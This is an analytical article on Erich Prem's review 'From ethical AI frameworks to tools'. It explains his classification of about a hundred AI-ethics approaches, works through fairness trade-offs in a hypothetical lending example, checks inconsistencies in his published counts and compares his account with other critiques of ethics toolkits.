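# Erich Prem's review "From ethical AI frameworks to tools": its classification, findings and reception

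## AI ethics before the review: from lists of principles to a search for tools

Erich Prem's *From ethical AI frameworks to tools* (2023), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, reviews about a hundred proposals for making artificial intelligence more ethical in practice, from software libraries to checklists. Prem holds doctorates in philosophy and computer science. He researches the philosophy of technology at the University of Vienna, teaches at TU Wien and directs eutema, a technology consultancy, according to CAIML's *Erich Prem*, a biographical page from TU Wien. He found that most proposals aimed at a specific ethical issue address privacy, fairness, explainability or accountability, and that those for the first three are usually algorithms or software.

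When Prem wrote, AI ethics had many sets of principles but offered engineers little help in applying them. AlgorithmWatch's inventory eventually listed 173 sets, of which only eight were binding agreements, according to *Politics by Automatic Means?*, a critique of AI ethics at work. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* reports that AlgorithmWatch also examined more than 160 such documents and found practical means of enforcement in ten.

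### What an ethical framework contains

An ethical framework is a document that sets out principles for AI along with the ideas behind them. Prem breaks the typical framework into four components: concepts (the basic notions needed for the debate), principles (the ethical requirements), concerns (the ways AI threatens those principles) and remedies (strategies, rules or guidelines for dealing with those threats).

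For fairness, the concept is bias, which the framework's writers have to explain first. The principle is that an AI system should treat people fairly. The concern might be that a system trained on a bank's old lending decisions will continue to disadvantage women as the bank did. The remedy might be a test for bias before release, or better training data. Real documents do not always separate the concept from the principle. Some use "fairness" for both, and "explainability" is used in the same two ways.

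Prem finds most of this pattern as early as 1986, in an article by Richard O. Mason that named four ethical issues of the "information age": privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility. Mason explained his basic notions, described how information technology threatened them and made recommendations. The European Commission's expert group followed much the same plan in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. The group added an assessment list for companies, and 350 organisations tried out the guidelines that year.

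### Principles borrowed from medicine

Prem regards these frameworks as a form of principlism, a method from medical ethics in which people make decisions by weighing a few principles against each other. He traces it to the Belmont Report, an American document on research with human subjects that followed a series of scandals. In the best known, the Tuskegee study, US Public Health Service doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated so they could observe the disease.

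The report, dated 18 April 1979, has three principles. Prem's lecture slides *Ethical and Philosophical Foundations of Digital Humanism* (2025) pair each with an example of its use. Respect for persons leads to informed consent, beneficence to the weighing of risks and benefits, and justice to rules about whom researchers may select as subjects. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress then turned the idea into a general method for medicine, with four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (the duty not to harm) and justice. None automatically outranks the others, so a doctor whose patient refuses a helpful treatment has to weigh autonomy against beneficence in that case.

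The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues applied the four principles of medical ethics to AI in *AI4People* (2018), which synthesized existing lists instead of proposing a new one. They thought the fit "should not be surprising" because bioethics and digital ethics both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments, as *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* recounts. They added a fifth principle, explicability, which requires that people can understand how a system works and find out who is responsible for it.

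Philosophers who practise principlism argue about the reasons behind their principles, whereas Prem observes that many AI frameworks only list theirs. Some of the listed items, such as traceability and system bias, are also new and have no body of work behind them comparable to the decades of writing on beneficence in medical ethics.

### How far the guidelines agree

Reviewers who compared the guidelines kept finding the same principles. Floridi and colleagues condensed 47 principles from six documents into the five just described. *Seen but overlooked*, a 2026 article on animals in AI ethics, explains what each covers. Beneficence includes human wellbeing, dignity and the environment. Non-maleficence includes privacy, security and caution about how capable AI may become. Autonomy means that people keep the power to decide and can take back any decision they hand to a machine. Justice covers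 shared prosperity and avoiding unfair systems.

Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents and identified eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Five appeared in more than half. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* reproduces the counts: transparency in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Thilo Hagendorff analysed 21 documents and found an average of nine principles in each. Prem considers the results of these reviews similar, or at least compatible.

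The agreement crossed political blocs. On 22 May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, announced that its members had adopted a set of AI principles. Three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has Chinese government backing, published fifteen of its own. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, found the two sets remarkably similar.

But the agreement on such a list may be weaker than it looks. Jobin treats privacy as a separate principle, while Floridi includes it in non-maleficence, so the list is tidy partly because of how the principles are grouped. Morley and colleagues themselves call the consensus fragile, because the documents use slightly different terms that may not mean the same thing, and no law stops a company or a country from switching to a more convenient set. They also warn of "ethics shopping", Floridi's name for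 picking whichever principles justify what an organisation already does.

### Why a principle does not settle a design

Even if everyone agreed on the exact wording of the principles, an engineer would still not know what to build. Principles are general because their writers leave out the context, and Prem argues that the important questions arise in that context. Different teams will interpret the same principle differently. Principles can also conflict. A change that makes a medical system easier to explain may make it less accurate, and an unranked list gives no basis for choosing between the two.

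A single principle can also fail to settle a decision. In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and in group B, 30 would. The bank can predict perfectly who will repay, and it approves only those applicants. It makes no mistakes, but it approves group A at twice the rate of group B.

Someone who thinks fairness means equal approval rates will call that unfair. The bank could keep the total at 90 loans and approve 45 people in each group, but it would then have to refuse 15 people in A who would have repaid and lend to 15 people in B who would not repay.

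| Rule | Approved in A / B | Refused, would have repaid | Approved, will not repay | Approval rate among those who would repay, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the perfect predictor | 60 / 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% / 100% |
| Approve 45 in each group | 45 / 45 | 15 in A | 15 in B | 75% / 100% |
| Approve 30 in each group | 30 / 30 | 30 in A | 0 | 50% / 100% |
| Approve 60 in each group | 60 / 60 | 0 | 30 in B | 100% / 100% |

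The last three rules all give equal approval rates, and each produces 30 errors. If the bank approves *r* people in each group, with *r* between 30 and 60, it refuses 60 − *r* good applicants in A and makes *r* − 30 bad loans in B, which always adds up to 30 errors. Changing *r* only affects whether the errors fall more on creditworthy people in A, who get no loan, or on the bank and the borrowers in B who default.

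These rules correspond to definitions that researchers use. In his lecture, Prem calls equal approval rates "demographic parity". Equal approval rates among the creditworthy are called "equal opportunity", and the perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity. Approving 60 people in each group satisfies both, but then 30 of the 70 people in B who will not repay get a loan, while all 40 such people in A are turned down, which violates a third definition, "predictive equality". *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* reports that over 20 fairness metrics are available, some of which conflict.

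Which row of the table the bank should choose depends on things outside the table, such as why fewer people in B would repay and what a default does to them. The word "fairness" alone doesn't settle the choice. The bank can't avoid choosing, because, as Prem points out, a running system always defines some fairness function, if only implicitly. If the bank maximises accuracy without thinking about fairness, it has chosen the first row.

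Prem also asks whether a whole system counts as ethical if one component passes a fairness test and another protects privacy, but he leaves the question open. He adds that many frameworks assume one or a few designers control the software, whereas modern systems draw on large code repositories and may involve hundreds of programmers.

### Morley and colleagues look for tools

Such complaints had been growing for some years. Hagendorff had noted that almost all the guidelines suggest technical solutions exist, but that very few explain any. In a survey that Morley and colleagues cite, 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions. Another research team had interviewed staff at five companies that develop AI. The developers knew that ethics might matter, but their employers seemed to give them no tools for it.

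Jessica Morley, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, and her co-authors argued that AI ethics had spent its first phase on the "what" and now needed a second phase on the "how". They guessed that tools existed but had not yet reached industry from research, and they set out to find them.

Their typology was in effect a grid of 35 boxes. The rows are the five principles from *AI4People*, of which Floridi was also an author. The columns are seven stages in the development of a machine-learning system: business and use-case development, design, procurement of training and test data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. A developer could look in the box for a given principle and stage for something to use.

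To fill the boxes, the team searched Scopus (a database of academic literature), a preprint server, the philosophy index PhilPapers and Google. They ran the first searches in February 2019 and followed weekly alerts until mid-July. The searches produced over 1,000 results. The team checked whether each was relevant, whether developers could act on it and whether it applied across industries, and reviewed 425 sources in all. Because a word like "autonomy" is too abstract to match to a tool directly, they first translated each principle into more tangible requirements, borrowing from the European guidelines. Autonomy, for example, became human agency and human oversight.

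The row for non-maleficence shows the typology at its best. A developer can begin with the principles of "privacy by design", which make privacy the default, carry out a privacy impact assessment at the design stage, and then use a program that removes data the system does not need. Later boxes contain a tutorial on making models resistant to malicious inputs and a method for verifying an autonomous agent's decisions. The deployment box has a list of questions for public bodies considering an automated system, and the monitoring box has a privacy audit.

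Other rows were much emptier. Nearly all the tools for beneficence belonged to the planning stages. The fullest box by far was explicability at the testing stage, which held statistical techniques for explaining a model's output after the fact. Morley and colleagues give two likely reasons. Explaining an output looks like a problem that mathematics can solve, and explicability seems to support all the other principles, because an explicable system is easier to check for fairness or safety.

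They doubted that these techniques fulfil the principle. One popular kind of explanation describes what would have had to differ for the decision to change. A lender that refuses a mortgage because of the applicant's gender could truthfully say that a much higher income would have changed the result, and so hide the real reason.

The deployment column was also sparse. Few tools helped developers assess how a system in use affects individuals, and even fewer dealt with its effect on society.

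Morley and colleagues also judged that the vast majority of the tools offered little help on how to apply them in practice. Even where programmers had published open-source code, the documentation was often limited and using the code required a high level of skill. This is a serious weakness in tools meant to save effort. The judgment rests on the team's reading of the tools rather than on trials with developers, and the team said that the tools' effect would remain unclear until people had tested them in real work. Two years later, in *Ethics as a Service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) again described a significant gap between the theory of AI principles and the design of actual systems.

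Morley and colleagues listed several of the gaps in their collection. They left out tools made for a single industry and could not see what companies had built for internal use. They also chose not to cover the very large technical literature on fairness in machine learning, much of which they considered slightly outside their scope. An empty box may therefore mean that no tool exists or that the search did not cover it.

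Prem inherited these limits when he took the typology's 106 references as his corpus. He admired the work but thought it concentrated on the ethical aspects and covered the proposals themselves in less detail. A developer can use the grid to find which principle a tool serves and when to use it. But the grid does not sort tools by type, and a developer has to do very different things to use an algorithm, a checklist or a software licence.

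## How the review classifies the proposals and what it counted

Prem sorted the 106 references behind that grid again by what each one gives a developer. He calls everything in the collection an "approach", whether it is a mathematical technique, a checklist or a tutorial. He also recorded which ethical issue each approach addresses, to see whether researchers propose different kinds of approach for different issues.

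### The corpus and the exclusions

Prem reused this corpus because Morley and colleagues' analysis was one of the first and most comprehensive on the subject and was often cited. He also thought it covered a particularly broad range of ways to implement principles. Using the same material let him check their findings.

About 60% of the references are academic papers. The rest include documents from standards bodies and associations, consultancy reports, blog posts, and software collections.

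Prem excluded four references. A "Trust-in-AI Framework" and a page about a fairness tool from the consultancy Accenture had disappeared from the web. He found no clear proposal for an AI system in the other two, the Moral Machine and a law review article on automated scoring. The Moral Machine is an MIT website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and the article makes recommendations for regulation.

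Prem also treated two references as outliers. One only describes a start-up, Hazy, and the other is a blog post recommending that design teams include social scientists. He writes that he left both out of his overview tables, but they appear there.

### Seven groups of approaches

Prem drew his categories from the corpus in what he calls a bootstrapping process. He started with provisional categories and noted what each reference proposed and which issues it addressed. He then removed categories with few or no references and regrouped the rest. He can't have applied this rule strictly, since two of the remaining categories, standards and licence models, have one reference each.

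He arranged the final categories in seven groups:

- **Summaries** are introductions, overviews and case studies. One is a survey by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues of methods for explaining "black box" models, whose inner workings people cannot easily follow.
- **Notions** include frameworks, checklists, metrics and declarations. One declaration is the datasheet that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, in which the makers of a data set describe its contents and how they collected it. A hospital could use one to check whether a set of X-rays includes enough women.
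- **Procedures** tell people how to carry out a design or an assessment. They include process models, which break the work into steps, as well as guidelines and formal standards. Prem's example is P7000, a standard from the engineering association IEEE that helps designers find out what a system's stakeholders value.
- **Code** covers algorithmic methods, design patterns (reusable solutions that a programmer adapts), software libraries and software assistants. One algorithmic method, saliency mapping, shows which parts of an image most affected a classifier's output.
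- **Infrastructure** means shared resources, such as data sets and online communities. The Equity Evaluation Corpus contains more than 8,000 sentences that its makers chose to reveal racial and gender bias. A developer can run two sentences that differ only in a person's name through a system and compare the results.
- **Education** consists of training material, such as the online tutorial on resisting malicious inputs that Morley and colleagues had placed in their grid.
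- **Ex-post assessment and agreement** covers what people do once a system exists, mainly audits and licences. The Responsible AI Licenses, for instance, let developers release a system on terms that forbid irresponsible uses.

Prem says the groups are only for clarity and presentation, and some of the placements are debatable. A datasheet, for example, is a document written about a particular data set, so it has little in common with the abstract frameworks in its group. His chart also includes several kinds of approach that he thought the corpus lacked, such as ethics councils, but the counts exclude these.

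Prem's definitions are useful because other writers use the same words loosely. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* compared 17 reviews of such proposals, including Prem's, and found that they used more than 46 terms for the proposals and defined few of them. Some reviewers used "framework" for a practical tool and others for a conceptual model. Prem uses it for a structure of concepts, so the frameworks in his count are not software. He was still presenting the groups in September 2025, in teaching slides hosted by CAIML (2025).

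### The count by kind

Prem reports 137 approaches. The approaches outnumber the references because one reference can propose several. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, counts four times, as an overview, a metric, a piece of software and training material.

| Group | Approaches of each kind | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 11 overviews, 5 case studies | 16 |
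| Notions | 25 frameworks or concepts, 5 checklists, 5 declarations, 5 metrics | 40 |
| Procedures | 6 process models, 2 guidelines, 1 standard | 9 |
| Code | 36 algorithmic methods (including design patterns), 17 software | 53 |
| Infrastructure | 7 online communities, collections or data sets | 7 |
| Education | 4 training or tutorials | 4 |
| Ex-post assessment and agreement | 5 audits, 1 licence model | 6 |

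Algorithmic methods are the largest category, at 26% of the 137 proposals. Frameworks and concepts make up 18% and software 12%. Algorithmic methods and software together make up 39%, so code is prominent in the corpus but not the majority.

To use an algorithmic method described in a paper, a developer has to understand it and often program it, which Prem says usually takes significant knowledge of computing, whereas a software library contains finished modules. Programs that an ordinary user could simply run are rare in the corpus. Prem's example is an assistant that learns a person's privacy preferences, and his source for it is a magazine article.

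### The count by ethical issue

For the second count, Prem assigned the references to ethical issues, and he reports 115 assignments. Most references have only one. He put references without a specific focus under "general ethical aspects".

| Ethical issue | Assignments Prem reports | References he lists |
|---|---|---|
| General ethical aspects | 27 | 27 |
| Privacy | 22 | 22 |
| Fairness and bias | 21 | 19 |
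| Explainability | 18 | 18 |
| Accountability | 12 | 11 |
| Transparency | 4 | 4 |
| Correctness and accuracy | 4 | 4 |
| Diversity | 3 | 3 |
| Robustness | 2 | 2 |
| Reproducibility | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 115 | 112 |

Privacy, fairness and explainability account for 61 of the 115 assignments, or 53%. But the 27 general assignments give little information about which issues attract attention. Without them, the three issues account for 61 of 88 assignments, or 69%. Adding accountability raises this to 73 of 88, or 83%, and leaves 15 for the other five issues.

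The "general" row may include some work on neglected issues. For example, it contains an article by Dorian Peters and colleagues on designing digital products for motivation, engagement and wellbeing. Prem could have made wellbeing a separate issue, but under his scheme the article doesn't count toward any specific issue. His count therefore shows which issues have dedicated approaches, but it may miss issues that broader proposals also cover.

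### Which kinds of approach address which issues

Prem then cross-tabulated the two classifications. A reference listed under "algorithmic method" in one and "privacy" in the other adds one to the cell for that pair. He did this for issues with more than ten papers and left out cells with a single case. The table below is built the same way from his published lists for five of the kinds, but includes the single cases.

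| Kind of approach | Privacy | Fairness | Explainability | Accountability | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic method | 7 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Software | 4 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Framework or concept | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Declaration | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Metric | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Explainability has the strongest link with code. Twelve of its 18 references propose an algorithmic method and eight offer software; some do both. Prem counts LIME, for example, as both a method and software. It explains a single prediction by making many small changes to the input and fitting a simple model to the results. By contrast, 14 of the 27 references on general ethical aspects propose a framework or concept, and only one proposes an algorithmic method.

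The review counts a reference with several kinds and several issues in every cell where they meet, even if its algorithm addresses only one of the issues. A column's total can therefore exceed the number of references on that issue. The cells show which kinds and issues tend to appear in the same reference, but not whether a particular algorithm addresses a particular issue.

Even so, the pattern fits what Prem found about how practical the approaches are. Frameworks cover many issues but rarely include guidance on how to build a system. The algorithms are precise, but each tends to solve a narrow problem. One fairness method in the corpus works only for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple family of statistical models, and another optimises a classifier for a definition of fairness that has already been chosen. Neither would be much help to a bank that hasn't decided what fairness requires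 of its lending.

### Errors in the published tables

Some of Prem's totals do not match the entries beneath them. The numbers in his table of kinds add up to 135, not 137. He left out five classifications he marked as borderline, but adding them gives 140, so they don't explain the difference. One reference he did not exclude, an article arguing that an emergency "big red button" comes too late, is missing from the table.

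Using 135 as the total barely changes the shares. Algorithmic methods make up 27% instead of 26%, frameworks 19% instead of 18%, and software 13% instead of 12%. The share for all code is still 39%.

In the table of issues, Prem reports 21 references for fairness but lists 19, and reports 12 for accountability but lists 11. In his cross-table, he also counts 12 algorithmic methods for fairness, but the lists support 10.

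The most likely explanation is that Prem left references out of the lists. A paper by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues on fair classification is not listed under any issue, and another, on balancing fairness and accuracy, is listed only under accuracy. Prem classifies both as algorithmic methods, so adding them to the fairness list would bring it to 21 references and 12 algorithmic methods. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit* is also not listed under any issue, and adding it to the accountability list would bring that total to 12. If these references were left out by mistake, the reported totals are right.

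Another problem is that all four excluded references reappear in the table of issues. But the main result holds after each of these corrections. Privacy, fairness and explainability make up 59 of the 85 specific assignments in the lists as printed, which is again 69%. Without the excluded references, they make up 58 of 83, or 70%.

Prem writes that privacy and accountability are among the issues that people most often address with algorithms. His counts support this for privacy, but the claim is harder to defend for accountability, which has three algorithmic methods and no software, against four frameworks and four declarations. Accuracy has four algorithmic methods, one more than accountability, although it has only four references in all. One of the three methods for accountability is also doubtful, since it is Nicholas Diakopoulos's article on how journalists investigate algorithms, which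 Prem also lists as a case study.

Prem is more careful when he presents the cross-table, where he names only fairness, explainability and privacy as the issues that people mostly address with algorithms and software. That version is more reliable. It also makes more sense to leave out accountability, because holding someone accountable for a system requires information that outsiders can examine, and a datasheet provides some of it.

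### How much weight the counts can bear

Prem wrote the review alone and reports no second coder. In such studies, two people often classify the material separately and report how often they agreed, which gives readers an idea of how much the results depend on one person's judgment. For *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, the three authors independently assessed which documents to include and settled disagreements by discussion. Prem does warn that some approaches were hard to classify and that readers should interpret the results carefully.

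Some of Prem's classifications show why a second coder would have helped. He applies the labels fairness, explainability and privacy to a paper on removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that language software uses. Fairness clearly fits, but it is hard to see what the paper has to do with privacy. He classifies an article by Rebekah Overdorf and colleagues as an algorithm in his table of examples but as a framework in his count. The only "standard" he counts is an IEEE entry whose reference is a course programme, and he also counts it as an overview and a framework.

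Prem's rule for mixed cases adds to the uncertainty. When a reference proposed more than one thing, he sometimes counted all of them and sometimes only the clearest. He counted LIME twice, but he counted SHAP, a rival technique that divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, only as an algorithmic method, although it was also released as a software library. Another coder could easily have reached a total well above or below 137. The broad contrast between code for explainability and frameworks for general concerns would probably remain, because the differences are large. The contrast for accountability is based on only three or four references in each cell, so reclassifying a couple of them could remove it.

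The corpus also limits how far the percentages apply to AI ethics as a whole. It omits most of the technical literature on fairness, so fairness algorithms were almost certainly more common in the field than in Prem's count. Apart from a few newer examples, Prem's classification describes the approaches of 2019, and the corpus predates the language models behind today's chatbots. Many of its algorithms explain or adjust classifiers, such as models that approve loans or label images.

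Prem counted what each approach was claimed to do, and he states that he did not evaluate whether any of them does it. The 22 assignments for privacy therefore represent 22 proposals for protecting it, whether or not they work.

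## What the review found missing and how Prem explained it

Prem also used the corpus to look for gaps. He thought that some steps of development had few or no approaches, that developers of approaches neglected some ethical issues, and that some useful types of tool were missing. These claims rest on less evidence than his counts because he supports them mostly with examples and other people's findings.

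### Nine steps from business case to monitoring

Prem divided development into nine steps to show when a developer could use each approach. He combined a five-step description by Saltz and Dewar, the seven stages in Morley and colleagues' grid and an earlier account of his own. A bank that wants a lending model, for instance, would decide what the model is for, design the system, gather old loan records, study them, clean and reformat them (pre-processing), train the model, test it, release it and monitor its decisions.

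| Step | Ethical matters Prem assigns to it | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Business and use-case development | Overall benefit and harm | Guide to public engagement on AI ethics |
| 2. System design | Stakeholder participation, human oversight | Privacy by design, IEEE standard |
| 3. Data creation | Ethical collection, integrity of the data | Datasheets, data ethics checklist |
| 4. Data understanding | Quality, accuracy, possible bias | Audit method for detecting discrimination |
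| 5. Pre-processing | Explicability, reducing bias | None |
| 6. Model training | Explicability, reducing bias | Two fairness algorithms |
| 7. Test and evaluation | Accuracy, resistance to attacks, data for audits | Bias audit toolkit, evaluation metric, model cards, the same audit method |
| 8. Deployment | Long-term effects on society, democracy and the environment | Responsible AI Licenses |
| 9. Monitoring | Long-term effects on society, democracy and the environment | None |

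Prem sees "a clear lack" of approaches for pre-processing and monitoring, and says that few authors deal with deployment or understanding the data. Later in the review, he lists monitoring, deployment and data creation as gaps, but not pre-processing.

Prem did not assign every approach to a step. He explains that many are useful at several steps and that the broad frameworks are hard to tie to any. Datasheets are also hard to place, because the makers of a data set have to think about the datasheet while they create the data, but it mostly helps people who later audit, deploy or monitor the system. An empty row in the table therefore means that Prem gave no example for that step, which is weaker evidence of a gap than a count of zero would be. The number of empty rows also depends on how finely he divided the process. Morley and colleagues had a single stage for obtaining data, while Prem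 has three steps for creating, understanding and preparing it.

### Checking the gaps in pre-processing and monitoring

The claim about pre-processing is wrong, at least for fairness. The corpus includes IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360, which already offered such methods. *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, the 2018 IBM Research announcement that Prem cites, describes nine algorithms for reducing bias, and two of the source papers listed for them have "preprocessing" or "pre-processing" in the title. In *AI Fairness 360*, a technical paper that followed in October, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) explain that a developer can use the toolkit to change the data before training, the training itself or the predictions of a finished model.

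A credit-scoring tutorial for AI Fairness 360 gives an example of pre-processing. In the training data, favourable outcomes are 17 percentage points more common in the privileged group than in the other. The tutorial corrects this with Reweighing, an algorithm that gives some records more influence on the model than others.

Suppose a bank approved 40 of 50 past applicants in group A and 20 of 50 in group B. It approved 60% overall, so equal treatment in this sense would have meant 30 approvals and 20 refusals in each group. Reweighing divides these expected numbers by the actual ones. Each approved applicant in A gets a weight of 30/40, or 0.75, and each refused applicant gets 20/10, or 2. In B, the weights are 30/20, or 1.5, for approvals and 20/30, or about 0.67, for refusals. With these weights, both groups have an approval rate of 60%, and the bank trains its model on the weighted records.

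Another example in the corpus is a paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues on removing "disparate impact". Their method alters the applicants' data before training so that a model can't easily distinguish the groups. IBM built the method into the toolkit. Prem lists the paper as an algorithmic method for fairness but does not connect it with pre-processing.

Prem's finding that monitoring tools were missing is better supported. Morley and colleagues put a privacy audit in their monitoring box, but an audit examines a system at one point in time, whereas monitoring has to continue. Outside the corpus, at least one monitoring tool existed before Prem's review came out. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, a study of toolkits found in a 2021 search, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) quote Amazon's claim that its SageMaker product can measure bias in models already in use.

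### Neglected issues

According to Prem, few approaches mention democratic control and governance. He also lists the political abuse of AI, its harm to the environment, the hidden labour of clickworkers, private funding of research, existential threats, and threats to social cohesion such as echo chambers. For this list he cites Hagendorff, who had studied guidelines rather than tools.

The corpus mostly supports his claim, since none of these issues has a row in his count. However, the guide to public engagement in the table above concerns democratic control, as does the AI Now Institute's proposal that public agencies assess the impact of their algorithms. Prem files the guide under general aspects and the proposal under accountability.

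He finds it "hardly conceivable" that algorithms or software libraries could deal with issues of this size. But he points out that engineers have long built systems whose failure could be catastrophic, such as the controls of aeroplanes and nuclear power plants. They follow strict rules and well-documented methods, and certification ensures that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The comparison works best where people agree on what counts as a failure, as they do with an aeroplane crash. A social network that drives its users into echo chambers may be working as its owner intended, so someone would have to decide that this is a fault before a certifier could treat it as one. Prem mentions research on democratic oversight that might help with such decisions, but says much of it still consists of concepts and frameworks.

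### Missing tools

Some of the tools Prem found missing are institutions or services. Companies had begun to set up ethics councils, and he considers Meta's Oversight Board the best known. He also found coaching and consulting missing, which he thinks are important because many organisations lack their own expertise. Prem discloses in the paper that he is a consultant himself. He found very little on how to use regulation in design, apart from a guide to the GDPR, the European data protection law. Published accounts of good practice were also rare, whereas doctors often document and discuss theirs.

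Labels and consent matter most when a developer can't fix the problem. Prem gives the example of a medical system trained on data that lack female patients, which a hospital may still want to use because collecting new data may cost too much or take too long. The usual answer is to warn people, much as a label on a washing machine informs the buyer. But Prem found few tools or standards for deciding what to tell people, how and how often to tell them, and how they can effectively consent. He also notes that a warning shifts the ethical decision to the user.

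Morley and colleagues' selection criteria probably explain part of this gap. The team was looking for material that developers in any industry could act on, so it would have passed over ethics councils and accounts of good practice in a single field such as radiology. Their absence from the corpus is therefore poor evidence that they did not exist.

### Prem's explanation

Prem suggests that engineers work on fairness and explicability because these appear to be properties of the AI system rather than of its surroundings. If fairness is a feature of a classifier, an engineer can improve it by adjusting the learning algorithm. If explaining a system means relating its output to its input, training data and parameters, an engineer can write a program that does so.

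Prem argues that asking whether a system is fair to society raises a social and therefore political question, and that adjusting an algorithm may no longer be enough. Reweighing does not answer that question for the bank. Prem expects that a broader view of fairness would lead people away from algorithms and towards frameworks, declarations and process models, which more often take values and context into account. The choice of tool for privacy also depends on how people see the problem. Someone who regards privacy as a mathematical problem will want an algorithm, while someone who regards it as a matter for the law or for individual choice will want regulation or an information label.

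This explanation is plausible and fits his finding that explainability has the strongest link with code. But Prem offers it only as a possible reason, and he did not ask any engineers why they chose their topics. Some of his results don't fit it well. Resistance to malicious inputs is a property of the system, but only two references in the corpus address robustness. The electricity used to train a model can be measured, and more efficient algorithms can reduce it, yet environmental impact is on his list of neglected issues. Even when engineers can treat an issue technically, they may need another reason to work on it, such as a customer or a regulator asking about it.

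Treating issues as separate properties also brings back the question Prem left open of whether components that each satisfy one principle make an ethical whole. He calls this compositionality. There is good reason to doubt that they do. Suppose one component of a lending system protects privacy by deleting every applicant's gender, and another checks whether women and men get loans at the same rate. The second component can't work without the deleted data. As Bellamy and colleagues explain, fairness methods need the protected attribute, such as gender, attached to each record.

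### His proposal to learn from medicine

Prem sees little reason to expect a universally accepted algorithm for even the clearest ethical issue. He proposes that people define a set of standard situations in which organisations use AI, then collect, publish and discuss good practice for each. If lending were one of these situations, a bank could look up how other lenders had chosen a definition of fairness and what had gone wrong. He hopes this would, over time, establish ethical practice and lead people to condemn unethical practices, as happened in medicine. Audits, labels, declarations and regulation could support it.

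The proposal deals with the lack of context that makes principles so hard to apply, but it depends on companies being willing to publish their difficult cases. Prem admits that software engineering has a very different culture from medicine. Most programmers don't need a licence to work, while doctors can lose theirs for ignoring accepted practice.

### Two other explanations

Wong and colleagues looked for the cause in the workplace and in the toolkits. They selected 27 ethical AI toolkits from 57 candidates and analysed what kind of work the users of each were meant to do. Sixteen of the 27 came from technology companies. Many describe fairness as a social as well as a technical problem, but most mainly support technical work by individual developers and data scientists. Many also recommend talking to the people a system might harm, but give little advice on how to find or involve them.

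The toolkits offered even less help with power inside companies. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO recommends that every team member feel free to "raise this Pause flag" when something seems wrong, but does not help an employee whose manager wants to release the product anyway. Only one of the 27 toolkits included resources for organising workers.

Wong and colleagues think the toolkit format is partly to blame. Makers want people to use their toolkits everywhere, so they leave out local circumstances, and the format itself suggests that tools can solve the problem. The team recommends more support for non-technical work, practical help with involving outsiders, and treating ethics as a task for collective action, which could include unions and walkouts. Their evidence comes from the toolkits' contents and documentation, so it shows what the makers expected rather than what happened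 when teams used the toolkits. They also acknowledge that their earlier research led them to look for gaps between what companies say about ethics and what they do.

In *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, Hollanek (2024) of Cambridge drew on existing reviews and concluded that most toolkits contain a "reductionist" idea of ethics, which limits how much change they can bring about. He contrasts them with toolkits informed by feminist theory, posthumanism and critical design, whose makers recognise that ethics can't become a box-ticking exercise for engineers. He thinks the ethical shouldn't be separated from the political.

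Prem, Wong and colleagues, and Hollanek all believe that technical tools cover too little of ethics, but none wants to abandon them. Their agreement is not fully independent, because Prem's corpus and Wong and colleagues' sample share some tools, including AI Fairness 360, model cards and Google's What-If Tool.

They differ more over what should change. An engineer at the bank might believe the lending model is unfair while her manager wants to release it next week. Prem's collection of good practice could show her what other lenders did. Wong and colleagues would also want her coworkers and organisation to support her, because knowing the better practice doesn't give her the authority to delay the release. Hollanek's criticism applies earlier, to a toolkit that led the bank to treat fairness as an item on her checklist.

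Prem's explanation is also compatible with Wong and colleagues'. Engineers may treat fairness as a property of the classifier because the classifier is the part of the business they are allowed to change. Prem observes that principles ignore business contexts, but he says little in his review about who makes the decisions inside a company.

### Prem's later work

On 6 December 2022, a month before the journal accepted the review, Prem discussed "The Uselessness of AI Ethics" with Luke Munn, a media scholar who had published a paper under that title. Hendrix (2022) reports in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* that Munn pointed to more than 80 lists of principles and worried that most were vague and often had no means of enforcement. TU Wien DIGHUM, announcing the discussion in *Luke Munn* (2022), asked whether tools and algorithms would be the solution or whether society needs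 "completely new pathways" to building and operating AI.

In a 2023 lecture, *Ethical AI Frameworks and their Limits*, Prem showed his table of approaches again and asked whether fairness is "just" a mathematical notion. He used the example of car insurance, where young men cause more accidents. He asked whether they should pay less if they agree not to drive at night, whether the insurer may install a device to check, and whether such questions belong to morals, ethics or politics. He was also harsher about labels and consent than in the review. Under the heading of labels, he wrote of a "fiction of consent", citing experience with terms of use and websites' GDPR consent requests.

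Prem's *Principles of digital humanism* (2024) puts these questions into a larger programme. Digital humanism is a movement that studies how technology and people affect each other and tries to shape technology for a better society that respects human rights. It takes its name from the Vienna Manifesto, which academics drafted after a conference in 2019. Prem summarises it in five principles:

- Digital technologies are changing people and their lives.
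- They must protect people and the environment.
- They should strengthen democracy and society.
- People can shape how they use and apply them.
- Machines are not people.

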